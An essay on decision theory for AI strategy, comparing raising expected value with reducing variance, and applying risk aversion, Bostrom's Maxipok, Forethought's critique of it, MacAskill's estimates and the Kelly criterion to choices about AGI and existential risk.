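# Raising the Expected Outcome or Narrowing the Spread: Two Aims for AI Strategy

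## Expected value, spread and attitudes to risk

A government or company may be deciding how fast to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do about everything a capable person can do intellectually, or whether to go on to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain. Any policy it chooses could lead to a range of futures, some far better than others. One aim of strategy is to raise the average value of those futures. Another is to make them differ less in value, so that less depends on luck. The same policy often serves both aims, but not always.

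Suppose we score outcomes on a scale where 0 is human extinction and 100 is a future about as good as anyone has hoped for. A cautious policy leads to either 40 or 60, and a bold policy leads to either 0 or 100. In each case the two outcomes are equally likely. Both policies average 50, so a risk-neutral chooser, who ranks options by their average alone, has no reason to prefer either. Many people would still choose the cautious policy, and their possible reasons for doing so would commit them to quite different choices in other cases.

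### Measuring the average and the spread

The expected value of an option, or its mean, is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the bold policy, that is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50. Variance, the usual measure of spread, is the average squared distance of the outcomes from the mean, weighted by the same probabilities. The cautious policy's outcomes are each 10 away from the mean, so its variance is 100. The bold policy's are each 50 away, so its variance is 2,500. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the outcomes. It is 10 for the cautious policy and 50 for the bold one.

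The economists Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, offered a stricter test of when one option is riskier than another. Take some probability from the middle of a distribution, push it out towards both ends, and keep the average where it was. The result is a mean-preserving spread of the original. For outcomes within a bounded range, they proved that three descriptions of "riskier" come to the same thing:

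- Y comes from X by a series of such outward pushes, at least to any desired degree of approximation.
- Y has the same distribution as X plus noise, where the noise averages zero whatever X turns out to be.
- X and Y have the same mean, and nobody with a concave value curve (one that flattens as the quantity grows) prefers Y to X.

Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997) found and corrected an error in one lemma of the proof in *Increasing risk: I. A definition*, and showed that all the paper's conclusions still hold.

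The bold policy passes this test because replacing each outcome of the cautious policy with a lottery that has the same average produces the bold policy. An outcome of 40 becomes a 40% chance of 100 and a 60% chance of 0, and an outcome of 60 becomes a 60% chance of 100 and a 40% chance of 0. Together, the lotteries produce an even chance of 0 or 100.

Many pairs of options with equal means fail the test in both directions, so some risk-averse people will prefer the first option and others the second, and there is no general answer to which is riskier. Variance still ranks every pair because it is a single number.

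### Diminishing value

Suppose the numbers on the scale are quantities of some good, such as money, and each further unit adds less value than the one before. The square root is a convenient function with this property. A sure 50 then has a value of √50, or about 7.07. An even chance of 0 or 100 has an average value of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, so it is worth less than the sure 50 even though its average quantity is also 50. Since 5 is the square root of 25, a chooser who values the good this way would accept a sure 25 in place of the gamble, giving up half the average quantity to avoid the risk.

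This calculation involves no distaste for risk as such. The chooser maximises an average throughout, but of value rather than quantity. In *What is Risk Aversion?* (2016), Stefánsson and Bradley illustrate this with a story by the philosopher Bengt Hansson. A professional gambler owns one copy of a book he is fond of, and he refuses to swap it for an even chance of no copies or three. An analyst tells him he must be risk-averse. The gambler disagrees, because second and third copies are almost worthless to him, so he would be risking a real loss for almost no gain.

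Diminishing value is therefore a reason to dislike spread in the amount of some good, but never spread in value itself. If the scale used to compare the two AI policies already measures how good each future is, it already accounts for diminishing value, and adjusting for it again would count it twice. So anyone who argues for the cautious policy on this ground has to say which good has diminishing value and why the second half of it matters less than the first.

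### Risk weighting

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, describes two people who would take a sure $50 over a coin-flip for $0 or $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of getting something than risk getting nothing. Under orthodox expected utility theory, rational people maximise the average value of their possible outcomes, weighted by probability, so Alice and Bob must both value each extra dollar less as the amount grows. Under Buchak's alternative, Bob can value every dollar equally and still prefer the sure $50, because he can give the better outcome less weight than its probability. If he squares the probability of winning, he values the coin-flip at 0.25 × $100 = $25, the same as with the square-root curve.

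So a single choice cannot show which reason is at work, though a pattern of choices can. Buchak draws on a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. It shows that if someone maximises expected utility with a concave utility curve, and would refuse a coin-flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 at any level of wealth, they must also refuse a coin-flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum, however large. The first refusal seems ordinary, but hardly anyone would make the second.

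The economist Maurice Allais found that most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No value curve fits both choices. Giving extra weight to the worst case does fit them, because removing the last 1% of risk then matters more than cutting a larger risk by one percentage point.

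People choose in this way, but whether it is rational to do so is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) collects the main worries, including that people who weight risk will make plans they later abandon, or will turn down free information. Stefánsson and Bradley raise a different objection. They accept that disliking risk differs from valuing each additional unit of a good less, but they deny that it calls for a risk function separate from a person's desires. On their account, people have desires about how chances are distributed, just as they have desires about outcomes.

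If the scale measures value itself, the orthodox theory requires indifference between the two AI policies, while either revision permits a preference for the cautious one. The dispute has also reached funders. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* examines how risk aversion would change a funder's priorities. It is part of a series on alternatives to maximising expected value. One purpose of the series is to test whether maximising expected value puts existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, ahead of every other cause.

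### Ruin and the value of waiting

A risk-neutral chooser can still turn down a gamble with a wide spread of outcomes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two players racing to AGI and a benevolent planner who decides for both. The planner deploys only if the value of AGI exceeds (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π, where π is the probability that deployment avoids ruin, D is the damage ruin does to each player, and I is a cost term. If I is zero and D is 100, the value of AGI must exceed about 22 when π = 0.9, but only about 2 when π = 0.99. The planner maximises "risk-adjusted" welfare, in the paper's term, but the only adjustment is multiplication by probabilities. The rule is therefore risk-neutral, and the planner is cautious only because D is large.

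A single comparison of averages can miss the effect of irreversibility. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) treat ruin as a barrier that cannot be recrossed. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin looks tolerable once, but over 10,000 independent exposures the chance of ruin is about 63%, and over 50,000 it is above 99%. Someone who judges each bet separately will therefore accept a series that they would reject as a whole. These totals assume that the risk stays constant. If the first exposure carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total never reaches 2%. Whether AI development resembles the first series or the second is an empirical question.

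Taleb and colleagues go further and argue that because ruin is permanent, its harm is infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh any real chance of it. This seems too strong. Refusing a technology does not reduce the risk of extinction to zero, so every option has an infinitely bad expected value and the rule can no longer rank them. (Infinite gains cause the same problem. In the St. Petersburg game, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each toss. The expected payoff is infinite, so adding a dollar to every prize does not change it.) Taleb and colleagues would reply that natural risks are small enough to count as zero, since life has survived about three billion years of them. That is fair for asteroids, but not for nuclear war or other dangers people have created, which a choice about AI must also take into account. Treating the harm of ruin as very large but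 finite preserves most of the argument and still allows comparisons.

An irreversible choice also gives up the chance to use information that would come from waiting. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains this with a forest that its owner can clear now, clear later or preserve. Nobody yet knows how valuable the standing forest is. Preserving it yields 320 if the value proves high and 60 if it proves low, while waiting one period and then clearing yields 140. At even odds, committing to preserve it for ever yields 190 on average. Waiting yields 230 on average, because the owner will keep the forest if its value is high and clear it if its value is low. Clearing at once is better only if it yields more than 230.

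That comparison uses only expected values, so the gain from delay does not depend on risk aversion. Delay helps only if the owner learns something in the meantime and waiting does no damage of its own. The OECD's chapter gives climate policy as a case where waiting does cause damage, since warming continues while governments gather evidence.

### When the future has only two values

Discussions of AI often reduce the future to two possibilities. In *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution*, a blogger describes a simplified story he associates with the forum LessWrong, in which a powerful AI either kills everyone or brings something close to utopia. He then explains why he doubts it. The simplification is drastic, but it makes the relation between mean and spread easy to calculate.

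Suppose the future is worth either 0 or 1, and let p be the probability that it is worth 1. The mean is then p. The outcome is 1 − p above the mean with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p, so the variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The variance is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5.

| Change in p | Variance before | Variance after |
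|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 0.40 to 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.0475 |

Raising the chance of success from p to q lowers the variance only if p and q add up to more than 1. If success is already more likely than not, any increase also narrows the spread. If success is unlikely, an increase can raise the expected outcome while widening the spread. A project that starts with a 10% chance, for example, must raise it above 90% before the variance falls below its starting value. Two people can therefore agree that a piece of safety research adds five percentage points to the chance of success but disagree about whether it narrows the spread, because one of them started with a higher estimate of that chance.

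But the rise in variance from 0.09 to 0.16 is no reason to leave p at 0.10. Buchak shows that raising the probability of the better outcome improves a gamble for anyone whose weighting increases with probability, however heavily they weight the worst case. A flattening value curve doesn't change this, because there are no intermediate outcomes for it to affect. With two fixed values, a mean-preserving spread is impossible because the mean determines both probabilities.

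A real trade-off requires a third possible future. Suppose halting AI development would guarantee a future worth 0.4, while going ahead offers an even chance of 0 or 1. A risk-neutral chooser goes ahead because the expected value is 0.5. Bob, who squares his probabilities, values going ahead at only 0.25, so he chooses the halt.

### The lower tail and the whole spread

Variance is also a flawed measure of what people fear because it doesn't distinguish a chance of disaster from a chance of great success. One policy might end at 60 with probability 0.8 and at 10 with probability 0.2, while another ends at 40 with probability 0.8 and at 90 with probability 0.2. Both have a mean of 50 and a variance of 400, even though only the first could end in disaster.

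The square-root curve scores the first policy at 6.83 and the second at 6.96. If the second policy instead ends at 38 or 98, its variance rises to 576, but its score of 6.91 is still higher than the first policy's. A risk-averse chooser with this curve therefore prefers the option with more variance. Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that such reversals exist for every concave curve that is not quadratic.

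Investors met this problem early. *Volatility* (Estrada, 2026) recounts that Harry Markowitz founded modern portfolio theory on variance in the 1950s, although he was already considering semivariance, which averages squared deviations from a benchmark but counts those above it as zero. He kept variance because of cost and familiarity. In 1991 he called semivariance the more plausible measure, being "concerned only with adverse deviations". With the mean of 50 as the benchmark, the disaster-prone policy has a semivariance of 320 and its mirror image has 80. Estrada gives the example of the software company Oracle, whose shares had an annual volatility (standard deviation of returns) of 91.7% between 1995 and 2004, mostly because they gained 289.8% in a single year.

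Estrada nonetheless defends volatility as a useful, if cruder, measure. Across stock indices for 47 countries and 65 industries, he found that a ranking by volatility had an average correlation of 0.86 with rankings by seven measures of downside risk. This is good evidence about diversified portfolios with long records of monthly returns, but weak evidence about AI, where the feared outcome has no past frequency to measure and may not be matched by an equally large upside. Even among the indices, the correlation was lower for the measures closest to catastrophe, at 0.79 for the worst loss and 0.71 for the largest fall from a peak. For some fat-tailed distributions, in which a single extreme event can dominate the total, the variance is infinite and so cannot be used to rank them by risk.

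People who want to narrow the range of AI outcomes mostly mean that they want to cut the lower tail, which is extinction or something about as bad. Narrowing the range this way also raises the mean. If the disaster-prone policy's bad outcome is lifted from 10 to 40, the variance falls from 400 to 64 and the mean rises from 50 to 56. If the mirror-image policy's good outcome is capped at 60 instead of 90, the variance falls by the same amount, but the mean drops from 50 to 44 and the bad outcome doesn't improve.

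Improving the worst outcome conflicts with raising the mean only when it makes other outcomes worse. Suppose that raising the worst outcome from 10 to 40 also slows progress enough to lower the good outcome from 60 to 52. The mean falls from 50 to 49.6, so a risk-neutral chooser rejects the change. A chooser who uses the square-root curve accepts it, because the expected score rises from 6.83 to 7.03.

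## Bostrom's rule: maximise the chance of an acceptable future

The best-known argument for putting survival first begins with an estimate of how many people could live in the future. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) considered the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, which has roughly 10¹³ stars. He supposed that an advanced civilisation could use each star's resources to run 10⁴² computer operations per second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second. On those figures, each century of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10³⁸ potential lives, or 10²⁹ per second. If people must be biological, and each star can support ten billion of them, the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

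Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, although this argument seems to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so any delay we could realistically cause would lose a tiny fraction of what they could support, whereas extinction would lose all of it. If the resources last one billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of the total, about as much as an extra percentage point of extinction risk. Bostrom therefore judged that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a century's pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in ten million.

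Bostrom addressed the argument to total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of well-being and count future lives as much as present ones. The argument also assumes risk-neutrality, but risk aversion strengthens it. A chooser who uses the square-root curve, or who squares the probability of the good outcome as Bob did, would accept about twice as much delay as a risk-neutral chooser for the same cut in risk.

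People who care mainly about those already alive may disagree. If no one alive today will live to see the settlement of space, extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years of life from each person, which Bostrom thought comparable to the harm of poverty or disease. If some people alive today might live that long, they have far more to lose from extinction, but also from delay, because they could die of old age first. Bostrom returned to this trade-off in 2026 with a model of when to launch superintelligence.

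### Maxipok and the two-cluster future

Bostrom also proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Humanity could survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe, for example under a permanent global tyranny or after a takeover by an AI that keeps some humans alive much as we keep giant pandas.

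Under maxipok, all OK outcomes count equally. This does no harm if the future is worth either 0 or 1, since every chooser discussed so far wants the good outcome to be as likely as possible. But suppose a future worth 0.6 also counts as OK. Someone following maxipok would then choose a guaranteed 0.6 over a 99% chance of 1, which few people would do on reflection.

Bostrom acknowledged that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, calls a strict version of this assumption Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, the value of the future is very likely to be either near zero or near some very high value, whatever people do. If people can also change the odds between these two clusters, and differences within each cluster are comparatively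 small, the best actions will be nearly the best at preventing catastrophe.

### When a safer future is a worse one

To test the rule, *Beyond Existential Risk* splits the value of an action into two parts. Let P₀ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone simply wastes the time or money available, and K₀ the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. Let Pₓ and Kₓ be the same quantities if that person takes action x instead. With catastrophe valued at zero, the gain in expected value is

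ΔEV = (Pₓ − P₀)K₀ + Pₓ(Kₓ − K₀).

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs. Maxipok is based only on the first term.

In the paper's main example, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone, and the risk that one of them does so this century is 1%. A strong world government would cut that risk to zero, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, lowering the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times.

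The existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The world government therefore lowers the mean by 0.04, from 0.99 to 0.95, yet it is the better choice under Maxipok. The world government also removes the spread, since the future is certain to be worth 0.95.

Suppose instead that the world government has a 5% chance of making the future worthless and otherwise does no harm. The mean is again 0.95, but the risk of existential catastrophe rises from 1% to 5%, so Maxipok now correctly rules out the plan. Under Dichotomy, the 5% loss could only take this form.

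| Option | Possible values | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 1 (99%) or 0 (1%) | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| World government, certain 5% loss | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| World government, 5% chance of a worthless future | 1 (95%) or 0 (5%) | 0.95 | 0.0475 |

Risk aversion could justify accepting the certain loss, but only if it is strong. Diminishing value can be modelled by scoring an amount V of some good as V^a, with a between 0 and 1, where a smaller a means more risk aversion. Without the world government, the expected score is 0.99 whatever a is, because 1 and 0 don't change when raised to a positive power. With it, the score is 0.95^a, which exceeds 0.99 only if a is below about 0.196. Someone who uses the square root (a = 0.5) gets a score of about 0.975 and still rejects the world government.

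An exponent of 0.196 represents extreme caution. Someone with this curve would accept a certain 3% of the full amount over an even chance of all or nothing, whereas the square-root chooser would require at least 25%. Risk weighting would have to be just as strong to reverse Bob's choice. He squares the probability of survival, which values the status quo at 0.99² = 0.98, and so prefers it. To switch, he would have to raise that probability to a power above 5.1.

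The numbers in the example matter more than the attitude to risk. If the risk of extinction were above 5% instead of 1%, a risk-neutral chooser would also want the world government. The risk-neutral chooser's refusal also depends on the loss being permanent. If the world government had only a one-in-five chance of being permanent, and would otherwise be dissolved after the bioweapons threat had gone, the expected loss would be about 1%, equal to the gain.

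### Three grounds for Dichotomy

The first reason for the rule is convergence. Bostrom suggested that "many sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track". On this view, a civilisation that achieves even 1% of what is possible will eventually achieve something like 90%, just as an object that passes close enough to a planet is pulled into orbit around it.

An economic argument supports this. People soon run out of things to buy for themselves, but their wish to do good may not weaken much as they spend more on it. Once rich enough, even people who care only slightly about morality would devote most of their additional resources to it.

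But some selfish wishes have no such limit, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to collect star systems. Even people who spend their fortunes on moral causes may be wrong about what is good. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of building endless temples to a favoured god. An immortal dictator is a harder case still, because such a ruler might learn what is good and not care, or avoid the arguments for fear of being persuaded.

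A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the paper, replies that people who want to do whatever is right, rather than promote a particular cause, should move towards the same moral beliefs as they pool their evidence. This is plausible, but it doesn't help with the dictator, who lacks that motive.

The second ground is that value may have an upper limit. The total well-being of everyone who ever lives could grow without end while its value levels off. Most people would think that a future with a hundred billion free and happy people on an unspoiled Earth already contained a large part of what matters. Few would give that up for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. A limit also avoids some paradoxes of unbounded value, including those of repeated gambles.

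It can even reverse the conclusion about world government, if the 5% loss is a loss of well-being. Suppose value follows the function tanh, which starts out almost straight and levels off at 1. If civilisation would reach 3 on the scale of total well-being, its value is 0.995, and losing 5% of the well-being lowers that to 0.993. Removing a 1% risk of extinction adds about 0.010 to the expected value, nearly six times as much as the loss takes away. If civilisation would reach only 0.03, where the curve is still nearly straight, the loss lowers the value by about 5%. That is more than the roughly 1% gained by removing the extinction risk, so the world government is again the worse choice.

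So the limit has to lie in a narrow range, low enough for most surviving civilisations to come close to it but high enough that we aren't close already. If well-being elsewhere in the universe also counts towards the total, anything humanity adds may be a small step along the curve. The curve is nearly straight over a small step, so a bounded view would then give much the same advice as an unbounded one.

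Another difficulty is that badness seems to have no matching limit, since making a future of terrible suffering ten times larger seems to make it about ten times worse. If so, bad futures will not cluster near zero, and survival could have a negative expected value. The commenter doubts that vast numbers of lives would be worse than death, because people could choose to end their lives, but makes an exception for suffering that someone inflicts as a threat.

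The third ground is that the best uses of resources may be far better than the rest. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses "valorium" for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If valorium is more than a thousand times as good as almost anything else a civilisation is likely to make, a future without it is worth almost nothing by comparison.

The evidence on how intense feelings can get is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, which suggests that the strongest feelings are less extreme than they might be. And few people would swap ten years as good as their best moments for a 0.1%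 chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten neutral years.

All of this concerns human minds, which did not evolve to be happy, so we can infer little from it about what future minds could feel. The paper leaves the claim open, which seems right.

### Shared resources and lasting effects

Even if valorium exists, different groups may control different parts of space. If those who want to produce it hold 30% of the resources, the future is worth about 30% of the maximum. That share could be almost anything, so the possible values of the future would not fall into two clusters.

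Division also narrows the spread. Suppose equal groups each have an independent 50% chance of using their resources in the best way. The mean is 0.5 however many groups there are, but the variance falls from 0.25 with one group to 0.0025 with a hundred. The commenter on *Against Maxipok* argues that very fine division therefore supports Maxipok, because if nearly all surviving futures are about equally good, the main task is to avoid extinction before the division.

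That conclusion holds only if the groups' choices are independent of anything we do now. If the values of the first AGI systems raise every group's chance from 50% to 60%, the mean rises by ten percentage points, even with a million groups, because averaging doesn't cancel an influence that all the groups share.

Uncertainty weakens Dichotomy too. Someone who gives a 50% chance that the future's value falls into one of two clusters, and a 50% chance that it could fall anywhere between them, must give substantial probability to middling outcomes. A defender could answer that Dichotomy deserves more weight than its probability because the stakes are higher if it is true. But by the same reasoning, more extreme theories would deserve even more weight, however unlikely they are.

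Maxipok could still be defended without Dichotomy if nothing except an existential catastrophe had permanent effects. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues, however, that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. An AGI with the task of enforcing a constitution could copy itself, store backups and check its later goals against the originals. Star systems may also be so hard to attack that whoever settles them first keeps them. A dictator could then turn temporary power into permanent power by using ten years of rule to secure another twenty, and reaching AGI within that time.

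The commenter questions whether AGI would be so stable, since new evidence could change how it understands even the concepts in its goals. This is a reason to doubt that any particular lock-in will last forever, but it doesn't show that only catastrophes have lasting effects.

### How much better could survival be?

In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) puts the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe this century above 80%. If we do avoid it, he expects the future to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If we use 80% and 10% as estimates and value the best feasible future at 1, the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Removing all existential risk would raise it by 0.02, while making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it by 0.72, or 36 times as much.

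These two complete successes have opposite effects on the spread. If all surviving futures have the same value, the figures are:

| Case | Chance of survival | Value if we survive | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimates | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.0016 |
| No existential risk | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Best feasible future if we survive | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

Making survivors' lives as good as possible multiplies the variance by 100, but this is no objection to doing it, because nobody is worse off in any outcome. A risk-averse chooser must still compare it with removing existential risk, but the difference in means is so large that risk aversion rarely changes the answer. With the curve V^a, a guaranteed 0.1 is preferred to an 80% chance of 1 only if a is below about 0.1.

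The factor of 36 depends heavily on the estimates. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), which sets out the model in more detail, gives a range from 1.9 to 9,801. The low end is based on a 65% chance of survival and a future half as good as the best, and the high end on a 99% chance of survival and a future 1% as good as the best.

Two essays by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse defend the low estimate of how good the future will be if we survive. *No Easy Eutopia* argues that on most plausible moral views, including bounded ones, only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. Such a future need not be unlikely if people aim for it. *Convergence and Compromise* illustrates this with aircraft, which engineers build all the time even though very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies. The low estimate therefore also depends on doubts that future people will aim for the right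 kind of future.

The chance of survival and the quality of what follows may also be linked. In Forethought's example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and an expected value of 19% if it survives. The badly run one has a 38% risk and a value of 1%. If someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance they did so in the badly run world, so the future they save has an expected value of only 1.9%. Using the unconditional average of 10% would overstate the benefit about fivefold.

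### What defenders of Maxipok can still say

Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, replies that the critics have refuted something Bostrom never claimed, because Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb "at best". A rule of thumb can give the wrong answer about a world government and still be useful. Its usefulness depends on how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might realistically follow, and he thinks the critics have not made that comparison.

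He also proposes a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that take us away from the best futures leave us with less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. These lock-ins would therefore count as existential catastrophes themselves. He accepts exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

This makes part of the dispute a matter of definition. Forethought counts a future as a near-total loss only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, so improving a future worth 5% of the best counts as work on quality. By Cotton-Barratt's standard, the same work could count as reducing existential risk. Both sides would then support it, and MacAskill's low estimate of the value of futures in which humanity survives would be evidence of a large existential risk. They would still disagree about how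 common futures of middling value are, and the rule would still not cover a guaranteed 5% loss.

A more practical defence is that preventing catastrophe may be easier than improving the quality of the future if we survive. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his position, and because of it he claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority. On his illustrative figures, reducing existential risk by 1% does as much good as closing about one thirty-sixth of 1% of the gap in quality. Work on survival therefore does more good if the effort needed to reduce risk by 1% would close less than that share of the gap.

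A single company or country can stockpile protective equipment or pay for research on controlling AI, but rules for digital minds or the ownership of space usually need many governments to agree. Work on these rules may also take years to have any effect, and Forethought accepts that superintelligence could arrive first.

Survival is also easier to agree on. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* notes that the United States, China and Russia might all agree to avoid doing things that would end the world, but would struggle to agree on which values to lock in. This advantage is smaller when preventing extinction involves a lock-in, such as a permanent world authority, because governments must then also agree on who controls it.

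## A double-or-nothing bet with civilisation as the stake

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen offered Sam Bankman-Fried an imaginary bet with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and planned to give away most of his fortune, had just said he felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen asked whether he would play, and whether he would keep playing.

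Bankman-Fried had one reservation, according to the transcript of *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022). If both Earths were in the same universe, people might have eventually settled the second one anyway, so copying the first would not double the total value. Cowen told him to set that aside, and he did. When Cowen objected that playing repeatedly would leave nothing, Bankman-Fried answered, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence."

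FTX collapsed that November, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. In *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, Constantin responds to the collapse by asking which of Bankman-Fried's beliefs about risk were false, but she doesn't want to reject calculated risks too. That seems the right approach, since we can't tell from the fraud where the reasoning about the bet goes wrong, if it does.

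### Why each round looks worth playing

If the world is worth 1 today, one round has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, a gain of 2%. After a win, the world is worth 2 and the next round offers the same odds on the larger stake, so the expected value rises by another 2%. At even odds, each round would be a mean-preserving spread, and the extra percentage point is enough for a risk-neutral chooser to accept the bet.

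| Rounds played | Chance that anything survives | Value if it does | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 | 35 |

After ten rounds the whole of the average comes from about one history in 840.

If the game has a known last round, the risk-neutral plan is to play every round. If it has no last round, no plan is best, because stopping after eleven rounds beats stopping after ten, stopping after twelve beats stopping after eleven, and so on. Someone who accepts every round because it improves on stopping now will play for ever. That is the worst plan available, because it ends in nothing with probability 1 and so has an expected value of zero.

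### Ways of refusing

The simplest way to refuse the bet is to deny that a second Earth would double the world's value. The bet raises the average outcome only if a win multiplies that value by more than 1/0.51, or about 1.96, so the second Earth must be worth at least 96% as much as the first. Bankman-Fried's own reservation could easily account for a 4% shortfall. This objection gives a risk-neutral person a reason to refuse Cowen's version of the bet, but not a version with slightly better odds.

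Other people would refuse because the bet risks killing eight billion people to create eight billion others. Many moral views treat killing as worse than failing to create, and on some of them we have no duty to create happy lives at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that such views have trouble handling risk. Even if killing an innocent person is always wrong, we still need to judge acts that have a minuscule chance of killing one. Banning all such acts would rule out driving to work, so people who hold these views must still decide how much risk is too much.

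Even slightly diminishing value is enough to justify refusing the bet. Someone who scores an amount V as V^a turns the bet down if 0.51 × 2^a is less than 1, which is true for any a below about 0.97. But if a win quadruples the world instead of doubling it, someone who scores by the square root (a = 0.5) values a round at 0.51 × √4 = 1.02, which is more than 1. Like Bankman-Fried, they would then accept round after round, with a 0.12% chance of surviving ten.

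Risk weighting has the same weakness. Bob, who squares the probability of the better outcome, values Cowen's bet at about 0.52 and refuses it, but he values the quadrupling version at 1.04 and accepts it. Both attitudes change how large the payoff must be before a person will stake everything, but neither rules out such a bet at every payoff.

The bounded view, given earlier as a ground for Dichotomy, puts a ceiling on value, and its attraction here is that it ends the game at a definite point. If the present world has more than 51% of the greatest possible value, no prize can compensate for a 49% chance of losing it. Someone who starts far below the ceiling might play a few rounds and then stop.

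A ceiling on value helps less if the chooser is unsure that it exists. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, considers people who average over moral theories, weighting each by their confidence in it. If both theories share a common scale, someone who is 90% confident in bounded value and 10% confident in linear value would follow the linear theory whenever the prize is large enough.

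One could also ignore very small probabilities. Suppose someone treats any probability below one in a thousand as zero. She accepts ten rounds offered as a package, because she counts the 0.12% chance of survival. She refuses a package of eleven, because she treats the 0.06% chance as zero. But if she is offered the same eleven rounds one at a time, she sees a 51% chance each time and plays them all. The rule gives little protection, because its answer to the same gamble depends on how the gamble is presented.

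### How much to stake: the Kelly rule

A gambler's standard response to a favourable bet that could ruin them is to stake only part of what they own. *The Kelly Criterion* illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a starting sum of $100 and 300 tosses at even money. Betting $1 on each toss gains $60 on average. J. L. Kelly's 1956 rule is to bet the fraction of current wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. For this coin that fraction is 20%, which turns the $100 into about $42,000 if 180 tosses land heads, the average number.

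For Cowen's odds, let f be the fraction staked. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f, so the expected change in the logarithm of wealth is

g(f) = 0.51 ln(1 + f) + 0.49 ln(1 − f).

This is greatest where its slope is zero, which happens when 0.51/(1 + f) = 0.49/(1 − f). Multiplying out gives 0.51 − 0.51f = 0.49 + 0.49f, so the Kelly stake is f = 0.02, or 2%.

Staking 2% in each of ten rounds produces a mean of only 1.004, against 1.22 for staking everything, but the standard deviation is about 0.06 instead of 35. Even ten straight losses leave 82% of the original sum. Staking more than about 4% is worse than not playing in the long run, because wealth eventually shrinks even though its expected value keeps growing.

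That last clause has long been disputed. The logarithm of wealth after many rounds is a sum of independent steps, so by the law of large numbers the average step approaches g(f). Someone who always stakes the Kelly fraction will therefore, with a probability approaching 1, end up richer than someone who always stakes any other fraction. Being usually ahead is a real advantage, but a risk-neutral chooser wants the highest average wealth. Someone who stakes everything for ten rounds finishes behind the Kelly bettor 99.88% of the time but has higher expected wealth, because the remaining 0.12% of cases pay 1,024 times the stake.

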